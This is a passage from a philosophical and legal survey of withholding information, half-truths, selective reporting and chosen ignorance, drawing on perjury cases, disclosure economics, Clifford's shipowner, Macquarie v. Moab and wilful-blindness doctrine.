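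López argues that the Court did not protect every literally true answer. In a footnote, the Court discussed a witness who says he entered a store five times when he had entered it 50 times. Unlike Bronston's answer, this one addresses the question, so it gives the questioner no reason to press further. The Court doubted that it was even technically true and added that we must judge an answer's truth by reference to the question, which is close to Stokke's idea. López infers that such an answer could still be perjury.

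A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *United States v. DeZarn* (1998). An investigator asked DeZarn whether a party held in 1991 had been a political fundraiser, and he answered "absolutely not". The fundraiser was in 1990, and the investigator had the year wrong. The court upheld DeZarn's perjury conviction because a jury could find that he knew which party the question was about.

In 2019 the legal scholar Robbins proposed extending the federal perjury statute to any "false, misleading, or incomplete testimony" that a witness knowingly gives to avoid or obstruct the discovery of the truth. South Carolina and Oklahoma already have similar wording. Robbins argues that the present law rewards sophisticated witnesses, and that juries can identify intent to mislead because they already judge intent to conceal in fraud cases. Defenders of the *Bronston* ruling reply that the questioner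 has far more power than the witness. Peter Tiersma and Lawrence Solan, for example, warn that a clever lawyer could trap a witness who hadn't noticed an ambiguity.

López doubts that the reform would achieve much, because he thinks the law already covers several of Robbins's examples. In one, Terrance Eddy had sent the Navy a forged medical diploma and transcript and denied under oath that he had submitted them. An appeals court accepted his defence that forged documents were not official ones, but López believes that the *Bronston* footnote would have allowed a conviction, since the context made the question clear. López also cites experiments that Skoczeń published in 2021, in which lay participants disagreed about how to interpret misleading statements. Even when they agreed that a statement was misleading, they disagreed about whether to treat it like a lie. This is a serious problem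 for Robbins, who needs juries to judge such statements reliably.

Robbins's proposed statute would make the most difference to a witness who conceals that she knows a robber. If a lawyer asks whether she knows him and she answers "no", she commits perjury under present law. "No" still looks very much like a lie if the lawyer asks whether she can say anything else about him, less like one if he asks what else she can say about the robbery, and even less if he asks whether she would like to tell the court anything else. López sees no clear point at which perjury begins, and he thinks criminal law needs one. He argues that if nobody asks her anything that bears on the robber, her silence could not be perjury even under Robbins's statute, because a witness has no legal duty to volunteer information.

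## Withholding what one knows

Withholding means knowing a relevant fact and not telling someone. A woman selling a house does this if the buyer never mentions the cellar and she doesn't volunteer that it floods. If he asks about the cellar and she says she would rather not discuss it, she refuses to answer. She conceals the floods if she acts to keep him from learning about them, for example by stacking boxes in front of the water stains. She can also tell a half-truth, such as "we had water in the cellar after the big storm in 2019", which is true but misleading because it leaves out the floods in all the other winters.

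If the seller refuses to answer, the buyer learns that there may be something to find out, and he can send a surveyor. If she doesn't raise the subject, he gets no warning, but he can still look for himself. The boxes hide what he would otherwise have seen. The half-truth may work best, because he thinks he has already heard about the water.

### When silence deceives

Sissela Bok's definition of deception covers attempts to mislead "by means of action or inaction, even through silence". Lerman (1990) quotes it in *Lying to Clients* and applies it to lawyers who deceive their own clients. She holds that deception by omission and by commission are morally identical because they have the same purpose and consequences. This is persuasive about lawyers, whose clients depend on them for information, but less so about people in general, because silence alone doesn't usually make anyone believe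 anything.

The seller's silence gives the buyer a false belief only if he infers something from it. He assumes that she would have told him about any floods, and since she hasn't, he concludes that there were none. He needs some basis for that assumption, such as a law, her professional role, a promise or something she said earlier. So silence deceives only if the hearer is entitled to expect disclosure and draws a conclusion from its absence.

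The entitlement needs defending, because the definition of deception mentions only causing a false belief. Suppose the family across the road also knew about the floods and said nothing. The buyer would have learned the truth if either they or the seller had spoken, yet few people would say that the family caused his mistake. Similarly, if a man's plants die while he is on holiday, we blame the neighbour who promised to water them, although nobody else in the street watered them either. We seem to treat an omission as a cause only when someone had reason to expect the missing act. If that is right, the entitlement is already part of the idea of causing a belief by silence.

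A harder case is a seller who has no duty to disclose defects but sees that the buyer thinks she has one. Perhaps he comes from a country where sellers must report every defect. She keeps quiet so that he will go on relying on his mistaken belief. Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception by omission. It is deception on the stricter view only if noticing his mistake obliges her to correct it. Many people would accept such an obligation in a private house sale, but far fewer would accept it between rival firms.

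Withholding information deceives the hearer only if he draws a false conclusion. If the buyer assumes that all old cellars are wet, a seller who breaks a duty to disclose has wronged him, but she hasn't deceived him about the floods. To deceive him, she must also intend him to draw the false conclusion, which was Mahon's point about the lazy tax adviser.

### Lackey on withholding and concealing

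Unlike withholding, concealing does not depend on anyone's expectations. To tell the two apart, we can ask what the buyer would have learned if the seller had been away that day. He would have gone down to the cellar and seen the tide mark, so she conceals it by stacking the boxes. Only she knows how deep the water was last winter, so he would not have learned that in her absence, and she merely withholds it.

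Jennifer Lackey built the distinction between withholding and concealing information into her definition of lying. On her account, a liar states what she believes to be false, intending to be deceptive, which means aiming to conceal information and not merely withholding it. Lackey wanted to count bald-faced lies as lies without separating lying from deception. She opposed that separation, which she called "an unhappy divorce", because she thought it would remove an obvious explanation of why lying is wrong.

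Fallis (2015) replied that bald-faced lies are not deceptive on any plausible notion of deception, and that separating lying from deception may be less problematic than Lackey suggests. Carson's cheating student seems to support him. The dean already knows that the student cheated, so the denial hides nothing from him. A defender of Lackey could say that the student conceals the admission that the dean needs before he can punish him. But there is no admission to hide until the student makes one, so refusing to make it looks more like withholding.

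Lackey's well-known example of a teacher called Stella raises another difficulty. Stella is a creationist but teaches her pupils the theory of evolution, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Lackey says that Stella is not lying, since she does not intend to deceive, and calls what she does a "selfless assertion". Schäfer (2024), in *It's not a lie if you're not intending to be deceptive*, argues that the distinction between withholding and concealing fails here and makes Stella a liar. The verdict seems to depend on what we take Stella to be hiding. She does not hide the evidence about human origins, but may well be hiding her own disbelief.

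### The stranger, the doctor, the negotiator and the seller

A woman on a train notices that a stranger's zip is open and says nothing. He still believes it is closed, and she could easily have corrected him. She may be unkind or shy, but she does not deceive him. He has no right to expect her to tell him, and he concludes nothing from her silence because he probably doesn't know that she has looked. An actor's dresser who keeps quiet about an open zip before a performance does deceive the actor if she wants him to walk on stage like that. He relies on her to check his costume, so he takes her silence to mean that everything is in order.

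A doctor sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray and ends the appointment without mentioning it. The patient came for the result and will conclude that the X-ray was clear. If the doctor meant him to think so, she deceived him, even if she did it to spare him a bad week before his daughter's wedding. If she forgot, she was negligent but not deceptive. If he had told her beforehand that he didn't want to hear bad news, he would have given up his claim to be told, and he could infer nothing from her silence.

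A negotiator who would pay up to £500,000 for a business opens at £400,000 and does not reveal her limit. The other side has no right to know it and doesn't assume that £400,000 is the most she can pay, so she withholds it without deceiving anyone. If she says that she cannot go above £400,000, she makes a false statement, which raises Carson's question of whether negotiators warrant such statements.

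The house seller's case depends on local law. Where the law leaves buyers to look after themselves, her silence resembles the negotiator's, at least if the buyer knows the rule. Many American states require sellers to disclose known defects in writing, so a buyer there can reasonably take a form that lists no flooding to mean that the seller knows of none. Hiding the tide mark behind boxes is wrong under either rule. Leaving buyers to look after themselves assumes that they can inspect the house, and courts that let sellers stay silent have long treated active concealment as fraud.

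### Why silence ought to reveal the worst

In these cases, hearers who misread silence take it as good news. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that they should take it as bad news.

Suppose a sender draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. She can show it to a receiver or say nothing, but she can't lie about it. The receiver has to guess the number, and the sender wants his guess to be as high as possible. If all senders kept quiet, his best guess would be the average, 3. A sender with a 5 would do better to show it. Once the receiver realises this, he can infer from silence that the number is between 1 and 4, and his best guess falls to 2.5. A sender with a 4 now has even more to gain by showing hers. Once senders with a 4 do so, the guess falls to 2, so senders with a 3 show theirs. The guess then falls to 1.5, so senders with a 2 do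 the same. Only a sender with a 1 gains nothing by showing her number, so the receiver should conclude from silence that she has a 1.

The housing market would hardly need disclosure laws if buyers assumed the worst whenever a seller withheld information. Owners of dry cellars would advertise them with a surveyor's certificate, and owners of slightly damp ones would certify that the damp was slight so that buyers did not assume it was severe.

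Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough about what had been withheld. So senders withheld information because they correctly expected to get away with it, not simply because they misunderstood the game.

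Withholding benefits senders if receivers are even slightly credulous. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever they hear nothing. Senders with a 3, 4 or 5 will show their numbers, and those with a 1 or 2 will keep quiet. The average hidden number is then 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average. A sender with a 1 gains 1.5 points by staying silent. Receivers could correct their guesses if they regularly learned the hidden numbers, but house buyers rarely get this chance. Most people buy only a few houses, and they may never learn what the owners of the houses they turned down were hiding.

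The argument can also fail when receivers are rational, because it assumes they know that the sender has seen her number. Suppose half of all senders never see theirs and so have nothing to show. The receiver can't distinguish these senders, whose numbers average 3, from those who have seen a 1 or a 2 and are hiding it. His best guess after silence is now about 2.6. A sender with a 3 still gains by speaking, but one with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent. A seller who wants to hide the flooding therefore benefits if the buyer thinks she might never have been down to the cellar.

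### Reporting only some of the evidence

So far the speaker has had a single fact to disclose or withhold. Someone who knows many facts can choose which ones to report. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things but not everything he knows. For example, he points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. The stamp is evidence, and it would be irrational for the customer to ignore it. But with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could apparently make the customer believe anything.

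Yudkowsky answers that the customer has learned both the colour of the stamp and that a speaker who follows a particular rule chose to mention it. He compares this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which has money behind it. If she picks door 1 and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room, whether she should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule, even though she sees the same empty room under each rule. If he always opens a door with nothing behind it, she should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is there, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when her first choice was right, she should stay with door 1.

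Suppose, for example, that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased to land heads 75% of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that three particular tosses came up heads. A naive hearer treats those three tosses as if she had seen them herself. Each head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely if the coin is biased, so three heads give a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, in favour of bias.

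Now suppose she knows that the reporter wants her to think the coin is biased, and will report three heads whenever he gets at least three. She must compare how often he could make this report with each coin. A fair coin gives at least three heads in ten tosses 94.5% of the time, and the biased coin does so 99.96% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9996/0.945, or about 1.06, so she learns almost nothing from the report.

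If the reporter's rule is to mention every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the report becomes strong evidence that the coin is fair.

| What the hearer knows about the reporter | Likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin | Probability that the coin is biased |
|---|---|---|
| He picked the three tosses before seeing any results | 3.4 | 77% |
| He reports three heads whenever he gets at least three | 1.06 | 51% |
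| He reports every head | 0.026 | 3% |

To a hearer who knows the second rule, the reporter's silence would have been far more informative than his report of three heads. Under that rule he stays silent only if he gets fewer than three heads, which is about 130 times as likely with a fair coin as with the biased one. A hearer who doesn't know that he was tossing a coin would not notice the silence.

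In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), Zack Davis makes a similar calculation with a different coin and concludes that selective reports never mislead a perfect reasoner who knows the reporter's rule, but can badly mislead one who is wrong about it. Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will give about 100 tails in 10,000 tosses, enough for a selective reporter to make it seem biased towards tails.

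The biases of different reporters might cancel out. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on something like this, because for any piece of evidence either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present it. Davis worries more about people who all select facts in the same direction because they face the same social pressure. He imagines a city where one political faction dominates, and nine facts that bear on a public decision. Three suit the faction, three embarrass it and three are neutral. People who report more than one embarrassing fact for every three that suit the faction face punishment.

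Davis measures the quality of the city's decision by the entropy of the facts that people hear, which is highest when all nine get equal attention (log₂ 9, or 3.17). If partisans suppress all the embarrassing facts, it falls to log₂ 6, or 2.58. If honest but cautious residents each mention one embarrassing fact, and don't all choose the same one, it falls only to 3.03. But entropy measures how evenly people hear the facts, not how far they are misled. Suppressing the three neutral facts would also give 2.58, although it would favour neither side. Whatever we think of the model, Davis seems right that people who can't report everything should say what they are leaving out, so that others can allow for it.

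Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding more, and the facts he mentions still count. The danger is greatest for someone who is new to a question and hears only one side. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says that such a listener's confidence in the clever arguer's conclusion should rise with each point he makes, then drop sharply when he stops, because she then knows that he has no more. Similarly, in a model from *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a listener who allows for the filter can rationally move away from the arguer's conclusion, because a weak argument from someone presumably offering his best suggests that he has nothing better.

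Real listeners seem to do much less than this. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants successful firms whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new firm. The examples influenced the bets even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. People can know that somebody has chosen the evidence without working out what it would have looked like otherwise.

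### When people may keep things to themselves

In *Secrets* (1983), Bok argues that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. She defines secrecy as intentional concealment and treats it as morally neutral until we know more about the case. She argues that people need some control over what others know about them to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. Kant made a similar distinction in a 1766 letter to Moses Mendelssohn, writing that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but would never say anything he did not believe.

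Privacy is the clearest reason for withholding. A woman who doesn't tell her colleagues about a miscarriage withholds nothing they had a right to know. If one of them asks, however, the disclosure argument applies, because her refusal to answer may suggest that she has something to hide. Kant saw this difficulty in his example of the thief, who will conclude that his victim has money if the victim says nothing. A refusal protects a secret only if the person would also have refused with nothing to hide, so someone who values her privacy should decline to discuss such matters even when the answer would be harmless.

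Other people's disclosures can also make a person's silence look suspicious. If healthy job applicants volunteer their medical records, employers will begin to suspect those who don't. The applicants who disclose do nothing wrong individually, but together they make it harder for others to keep their records private without arousing suspicion. One remedy is to forbid employers to use the information at all. Similarly, when a defendant in an American criminal trial chooses not to testify, the judge must, if he asks, instruct the jury not to hold his silence against him.

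Doctors, lawyers and friends have a duty to withhold what people tell them in confidence. Bok bases this duty on people's control over information about themselves, respect for their relationships, the promise of silence, and the benefit to society when people can safely seek help. None of these reasons is absolute. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if this means breaking the patient's confidence.

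Some information is dangerous in itself. A chemist who knows how to make a nerve agent from common materials has good reason not to explain it, and the people she keeps in ignorance are mostly safer for it. But outsiders cannot easily check a claim of danger, and officials have used such claims to hide their own failures. Bok is therefore much more suspicious of secrecy when people with power over others demand it. The chemist can reduce this worry by saying openly that she knows the method and will not publish it, so that other experts can question her reasons. Pretending that no such method exists would be a lie, and would keep others from knowing that there is anything to question.

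### Pure omissions and half-truths in *Macquarie v. Moab*

Company directors may also prefer to keep bad news to themselves, but securities law limits how far they can do so. The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids in bulk. According to Moab, an investor, the largest product in Macquarie's tanks was No. 6 fuel oil, which is about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the International Maritime Organization capped the sulphur content of ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that its customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining. Its share price fell by about 41%.

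Moab sued under Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies to make untrue statements of material fact or to omit facts needed to make the "statements made" not misleading. A separate regulation, Item 303, requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that breaking Item 303 was enough by itself to support Moab's claim.

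The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sotomayor distinguished pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning, from half-truths, which are true as far as they go but omit critical qualifying information. A child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake makes a pure omission, while a child who tells them he had dessert tells a half-truth. The Court held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths, because an omission can't make a statement misleading unless there is a statement. It contrasted the rule with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, whether or not the omission makes anything else misleading.

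Moab and the US government had argued that investors know about Item 303, and so will take a report that mentions no bad trend to mean that the company knows of none. This argument from entitlement and inference seems right as an account of how silence misleads, but the Court rejected it as a reading of the rule. The justices reasoned that it would ignore the words "statements made" and turn a rule against fraud into a general duty of disclosure. The SEC can still punish companies for breaking Item 303. The Court's example of a pure omission was a company that files no report at all, in which case there is no list of trends that investors could take as complete. The Court expressly declined to decide what counts as a statement or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

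Later cases have depended on those questions. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie*, the judges dismissed the claim based on pure omissions but held that the Supreme Court had left their earlier analysis of the half-truths intact. Investors must also show that the missing fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly changed the total mix of information. *The Post-Macquarie Securities Fraud by Omission Landscape*, a survey by the law firm Katten, finds that courts still require this.

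A statement about one thing can make silence about another misleading, but it is hard to say how closely the two must be related. At the Supreme Court, Moab's lawyer argued that omitting anything on the "same subject" could make a statement a half-truth, and that courts should define the subject broadly. According to Katten's *Half-Truths* (2026), no court had directly ruled on the question in those terms until *Newtyn Partners v. Alliance Data Systems*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in January 2026. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Class Action* reports that Alliance Data had spun off a loyalty rewards programme, which it said had a "stable client base" and "deep, long-standing relationships". The investors alleged that some of the programme's sponsors had already indicated that they meant to leave, or were at risk of leaving. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim,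 holding that such general statements do not become half-truths merely because the company could have disclosed more.

Under this approach, a vague statement is safer for a company than a specific one, even if both leave investors with the same false impression. The Supreme Court left open whether Rules 10b-5(a) and (c), which prohibit fraudulent schemes, cover pure omissions, so investors might sue under those rules instead. But the law firm McDermott Will & Emery warns in the National Law Review that many courts require some conduct beyond a misstatement or a misleading omission.

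## Not finding out: careless inquiry and chosen ignorance

People can withhold only what they know, so someone who would hate to disclose a fact has a motive not to learn it. William Clifford gave the best-known example in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. Others have suggested that she may not be seaworthy, and he considers an expensive overhaul. But he reminds himself that she has survived many storms, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

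If the owner told the emigrants that the ship was sound, he was not lying, because he believed it. Clifford still holds him guilty of their deaths, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

### The shipowner's three faults

The owner fails as a believer because he is surer of the ship than his evidence allows, and as an inquirer because he never has it examined. He also fails the emigrants, who rely on him, by letting them sail in it.

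These faults can occur separately. An owner who told his captains years ago never to bother him with reports of leaks hears only good news, so his confidence may fit the evidence he has, but his inquiry is terrible. Another owner who keeps his doubts and sends the ship anyway believes nothing without evidence, yet he treats the emigrants worse than a man who sincerely thinks them safe. Someone who deceives himself about a yacht he sails alone has no passengers depending on him.

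Clifford would not excuse the yachtsman, because he thinks no belief is a private matter. We inherit our beliefs from others and pass them on, and a man who is careless about what he believes encourages his neighbours to be careless about what they tell him. This argument is persuasive about ships, but Clifford extends it to every belief, however trivial, and offers little evidence that carelessness about trivial beliefs does harm.

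Clifford also imagines that the ship was sound and made many more voyages. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty, but "only not found out". This seems right about the owner's belief and his inquiry, since both were settled before the ship sailed. It is harder to accept about his treatment of the passengers, who drown in one version and arrive in the other. But if Clifford is right even just about the inquiry, a true conclusion does not show that anyone inquired properly.

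### Four ways of not finding out

Clifford's shipowner never had his ship examined. The woman selling the house with the wet cellar could likewise not have the cellar examined, or she could inquire in a way that keeps her from learning the answer.

| Failure | Test | The seller's version |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | Did she have a reason to ask, and an affordable way to do it? | She sees a tide mark on the cellar wall and never asks the neighbours about it. |
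| Asking ineffectively | If the unwelcome answer were true, would this inquiry probably have revealed it? | She inspects the cellar once, in August. |
| Stopping when the answer suits | Would she have stopped here if the latest evidence had pointed the other way? | She consults builders until one of them blames condensation. |
| Arranging not to know | Would she have found out if she had left things alone? | She tells the plumber to keep anything he notices about damp to himself. |

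Suppose a cellar that never floods looks dry in 98% of inspections, and one that floods every winter looks dry in 95% of August inspections. A dry result in August is then only 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, times as likely if the cellar never floods, so she learns almost nothing from it. After heavy rain in January, a cellar prone to flooding might look dry only 10% of the time, and a dry result would be 9.8 times as likely in one that never floods. In either month, she can truthfully say that she checked. This comparison does not show whether she chose August on purpose, but it may help to ask whether she would have accepted the same inspection if she had been buying the house.

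Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "motivated stopping" to mean ending a search because one likes the answer, and "motivated continuation" to mean prolonging it because one does not. The seller who goes from builder to builder does both. Suppose that the cellar floods and that each builder independently has an 80% chance of saying so. If she asks one builder, she has a 20% chance of hearing that the cellar is dry. If she asks up to five and stops at the first one who says it is dry, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

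Stopping early does not by itself mislead her. Suppose the fifth builder is the first to say "dry", and that builders are as reliable about dry cellars as about ones that flood. Each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of four, so four opinions for flooding and one against still favour flooding by 64 to 1. She goes wrong only if she treats the last opinion as the result and forgets the others, in effect reporting selectively to herself.

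### Whether there are norms of inquiry

Most people would say that the seller ought to have looked, but philosophers disagree about what sort of "ought" this is. Clifford wrote that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". This is a rule about belief, and people can obey it by believing nothing. Clifford says that a man who has no time to study a question should have no time to believe either. The seller can follow this advice if she sees the tide mark, doesn't look into it, and deliberately forms no opinion.

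Evidentialists, who hold that a belief's justification depends entirely on the believer's evidence, accept a similar limit. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's 1985 concession that justified beliefs can result from "epistemically irresponsible actions". On their view, the owner whose captains keep quiet may well be justified in thinking his ship is sound. Feldman treats whether to gather more evidence as a moral or prudential question that falls outside epistemology.

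Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, challenges this division. "Zetetic" comes from the Greek for seeking, and she uses it to describe norms of inquiry. Her central example is the Zetetic Instrumental Principle, which says that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to do so. Suppose she wants to count the windows of the Chrysler Building, and to do this she must stand outside Grand Central Station for an hour and concentrate. During that hour she could also learn a great deal about the passers-by. Epistemologists normally hold that people are always permitted to believe what they have excellent evidence for. But she will lose count if she follows the evidence about the passers-by, so the Zetetic Instrumental Principle forbids beliefs that the usual norm allows.

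One could avoid the conflict by classing the principle as practical and the permission as epistemic. Friedman rejects this because she thinks norms for gaining knowledge are epistemic if anything is. She gives up the blanket permission instead, and admits that this is uncomfortable because it implies that someone can make an epistemic mistake by coming to know something.

Several philosophers prefer to keep the permission. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* (2021) tries to resolve the tension while treating inquiry as an activity with an aim. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical, and Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, argues that none of them is epistemic. Thorstad argues partly by contrasting two kinds of deliberation. To decide whether to believe that the cellar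 floods, the seller has to consider whether it does, but to decide whether to investigate, she also has to consider how much the answer matters, how much time and money it would take to find out, and what else she could look into.

Thorstad does not deny that such norms can be true and important, so he could agree with Friedman that the seller ought to have gone down to the cellar. A more serious limitation of Friedman's principle here is that it applies only to people who want an answer, and the seller would rather not have one. Friedman says there are many other norms of inquiry, but a norm that covers this seller cannot depend on her wanting an answer.

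Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, suggest that people may acquire a duty to gather evidence simply by taking a stance on a question. They argue from how we criticise one another. In one example, Gabe announces that there are 10% fewer jobs in finance than last year, which he read in an old copy of the *Economist* that he assumed was current. On learning this, we would trust him less, even if the figure turned out to be right and he had no other evidence against it. Flores and Woodard take this loss of trust as a sign that he has broken an epistemic norm, because we come to doubt that he forms beliefs well, which we do not usually do when we blame someone for lying.

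We also trust a thermometer less when it sticks, without accusing it of anything. Flores and Woodard therefore add that the loss of trust counts as criticism only if we also judge the person blameworthy or think he has damaged our relationship with him. This seems to weaken their argument, since Thorstad could reply that the blame is practical or moral. Their suggestion about taking a stance also doesn't cover the seller who holds no opinion. To explain what she has done wrong, we probably need to consider what other people could expect of her.

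### What a person should have known

In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) says that someone should have known a fact when three conditions are met: another person has, or would have, legitimate expectations about what she knows or how she has inquired; she would have to know the fact to meet those expectations; and she doesn't know it. Goldberg holds that all three can be met even when she had no evidence from which she could have known the fact. The expectations may come from a role, such as doctor or sanitation worker, or from morality and epistemic standards more generally.

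This explains why we judge the seller and the family across the road differently, even if none of them has ever been in the cellar. A buyer can reasonably expect an owner, but not her neighbours, to know whether her house floods. Having no opinion does not excuse the seller, because the buyer was entitled to expect her to have one.

We can say that someone should have known something without blaming her for not knowing it. In a note to *Should have known*, Goldberg accepts that she may have had no reasonable way of finding out. He thinks "should" here often reflects what others could rightly expect of her, even when, through no fault of her own, she was unable to comply.

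*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (Simion 2024) discusses a doctor who still thinks that stress causes stomach ulcers, despite widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. On Goldberg's account, the doctor's belief is improper because patients expect doctors to keep up with research. Simion objects that this makes the standard depend too much on local custom. In a society where people never shared information about sexual assault, nobody would expect anyone to take a victim's testimony seriously, so on Goldberg's account nobody would be at fault for ignoring it. She argues that he cannot just call such a custom illegitimate, because he bases legitimate expectations on what makes cooperation practically rational, and bad customs can meet that standard too.

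Her objection also applies to houses. If all the sellers in a town avoided looking in their cellars, and everybody knew this, buyers there wouldn't expect them to look. Goldberg could then say that no seller had let a buyer down, but the sellers' ignorance would still come from bad inquiry. Simion distinguishes whether a belief is justified now from whether the person inquired responsibly over time. Goldberg's account seems better suited to a third question, whether the person failed those who relied on them.

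### The cost of finding out

Nobody can investigate everything, and the philosopher Brian Hedden points out that rationality does not require us to spend the rest of our days reading Wikipedia. Clifford's answer to the busy man is too severe for ordinary life, because people must rely on mechanics, maps and doctors. But he does allow people to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief. He also allows them to rely on what earlier generations learned, as long as they don't use it to stifle their own doubts or hamper other people's inquiries.

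Flores and Woodard suggest that other demands may override a duty to inquire, and that people may have some freedom in how they fulfil it. Courts also recognise limits. In *Crawford v. Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a doctor was not negligent merely because he had missed a recent *Lancet* article about a danger of the procedure he used, though ignoring a series of warnings might have been negligent.

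Cost is still a convenient excuse for not finding out, and it matters whose costs we count. Suppose the tide mark suggests a 20% chance of serious flooding, a survey costs £400, and an uninformed buyer would overpay by £30,000 if the cellar floods. The survey would save the buyer £6,000 on average, well worth the fee. But a seller who has to disclose the result would lose £6,000 on average, so she has a reason to avoid even a free survey. A fair test of her excuse is whether she would have paid the £400 if she had expected good news.

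When inquiry really would take too much time or effort, people can delegate it. *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, an essay addressed to members of the effective altruism movement, recommends that people who do so keep track of whom they are relying on and tell others. Otherwise several people may repeat one person's guess, and it will look like a consensus. It would be even easier for the seller to say that she has never checked.

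### People who would rather not know

In "Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room" (2007), the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested whether people avoid information that might oblige them to be generous. In their baseline game, one participant, the dictator, chose between option A, which gave him $6 and another participant $1, and option B, which gave them $5 each. Most dictators (74%) chose B.

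In the hidden-information version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the other participant would get. The other participant's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, so that A gave them $5 and B gave them $1. The dictator could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% did not. When the payoffs were the same as in the baseline game, only 38% of dictators chose B.

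A dictator who stays ignorant can reasonably defend taking the $6. As far as he knows, either option gives the other participant $3 on average. But if he had clicked and then chosen whichever option gave the other participant $5, he would have earned $5.50 on average. So by not clicking he gains 50 cents and costs the other participant $2, on average. As with Clifford's shipowner, the decision looks reasonable only if you ignore how he came to be so badly informed.

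The 38% figure in the original experiment came from only 16 dictators, but many researchers have since run versions of it. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their actions affected others. Participants behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

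Some of these participants may have been inattentive or lazy. But Vu and colleagues also found that participants who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more altruistic than those whom the experimenters told automatically. This suggests that generous people are more likely to look, which fits the idea that others avoid looking because not knowing gives them an excuse. The experiments measure choices made in a few seconds for small sums, so we can't infer from them how long a shipowner or a house seller would keep avoiding the facts.

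### The legal test for wilful blindness

The law treats some people who avoid a fact as though they knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must both believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. He failed to find SEB's patent and reported no infringement. Pentalpha sold its fryers to companies that resold them in the United States, and SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing those companies to infringe the patent.

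The Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge of the patent, and that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. It rejected the appeals court's weaker standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk. It distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which he should have known of such a risk but did not. Pentalpha's chief executive held American patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually had no American markings. The Court saw no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. In dissent, Justice Kennedy objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

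Pentalpha did ask, but in a way that was unlikely to find the answer, and it had a lawyer's letter to show anyone who doubted it. The test is harder to apply to people who don't look. Most of the dictators who didn't press the button would probably count as innocent, because they thought the chance of a conflict was only 50% and did nothing to avoid the information. A seller who never investigates the tide mark has a similar defence, but she loses it if she thinks flooding is highly probable and silences the plumber.

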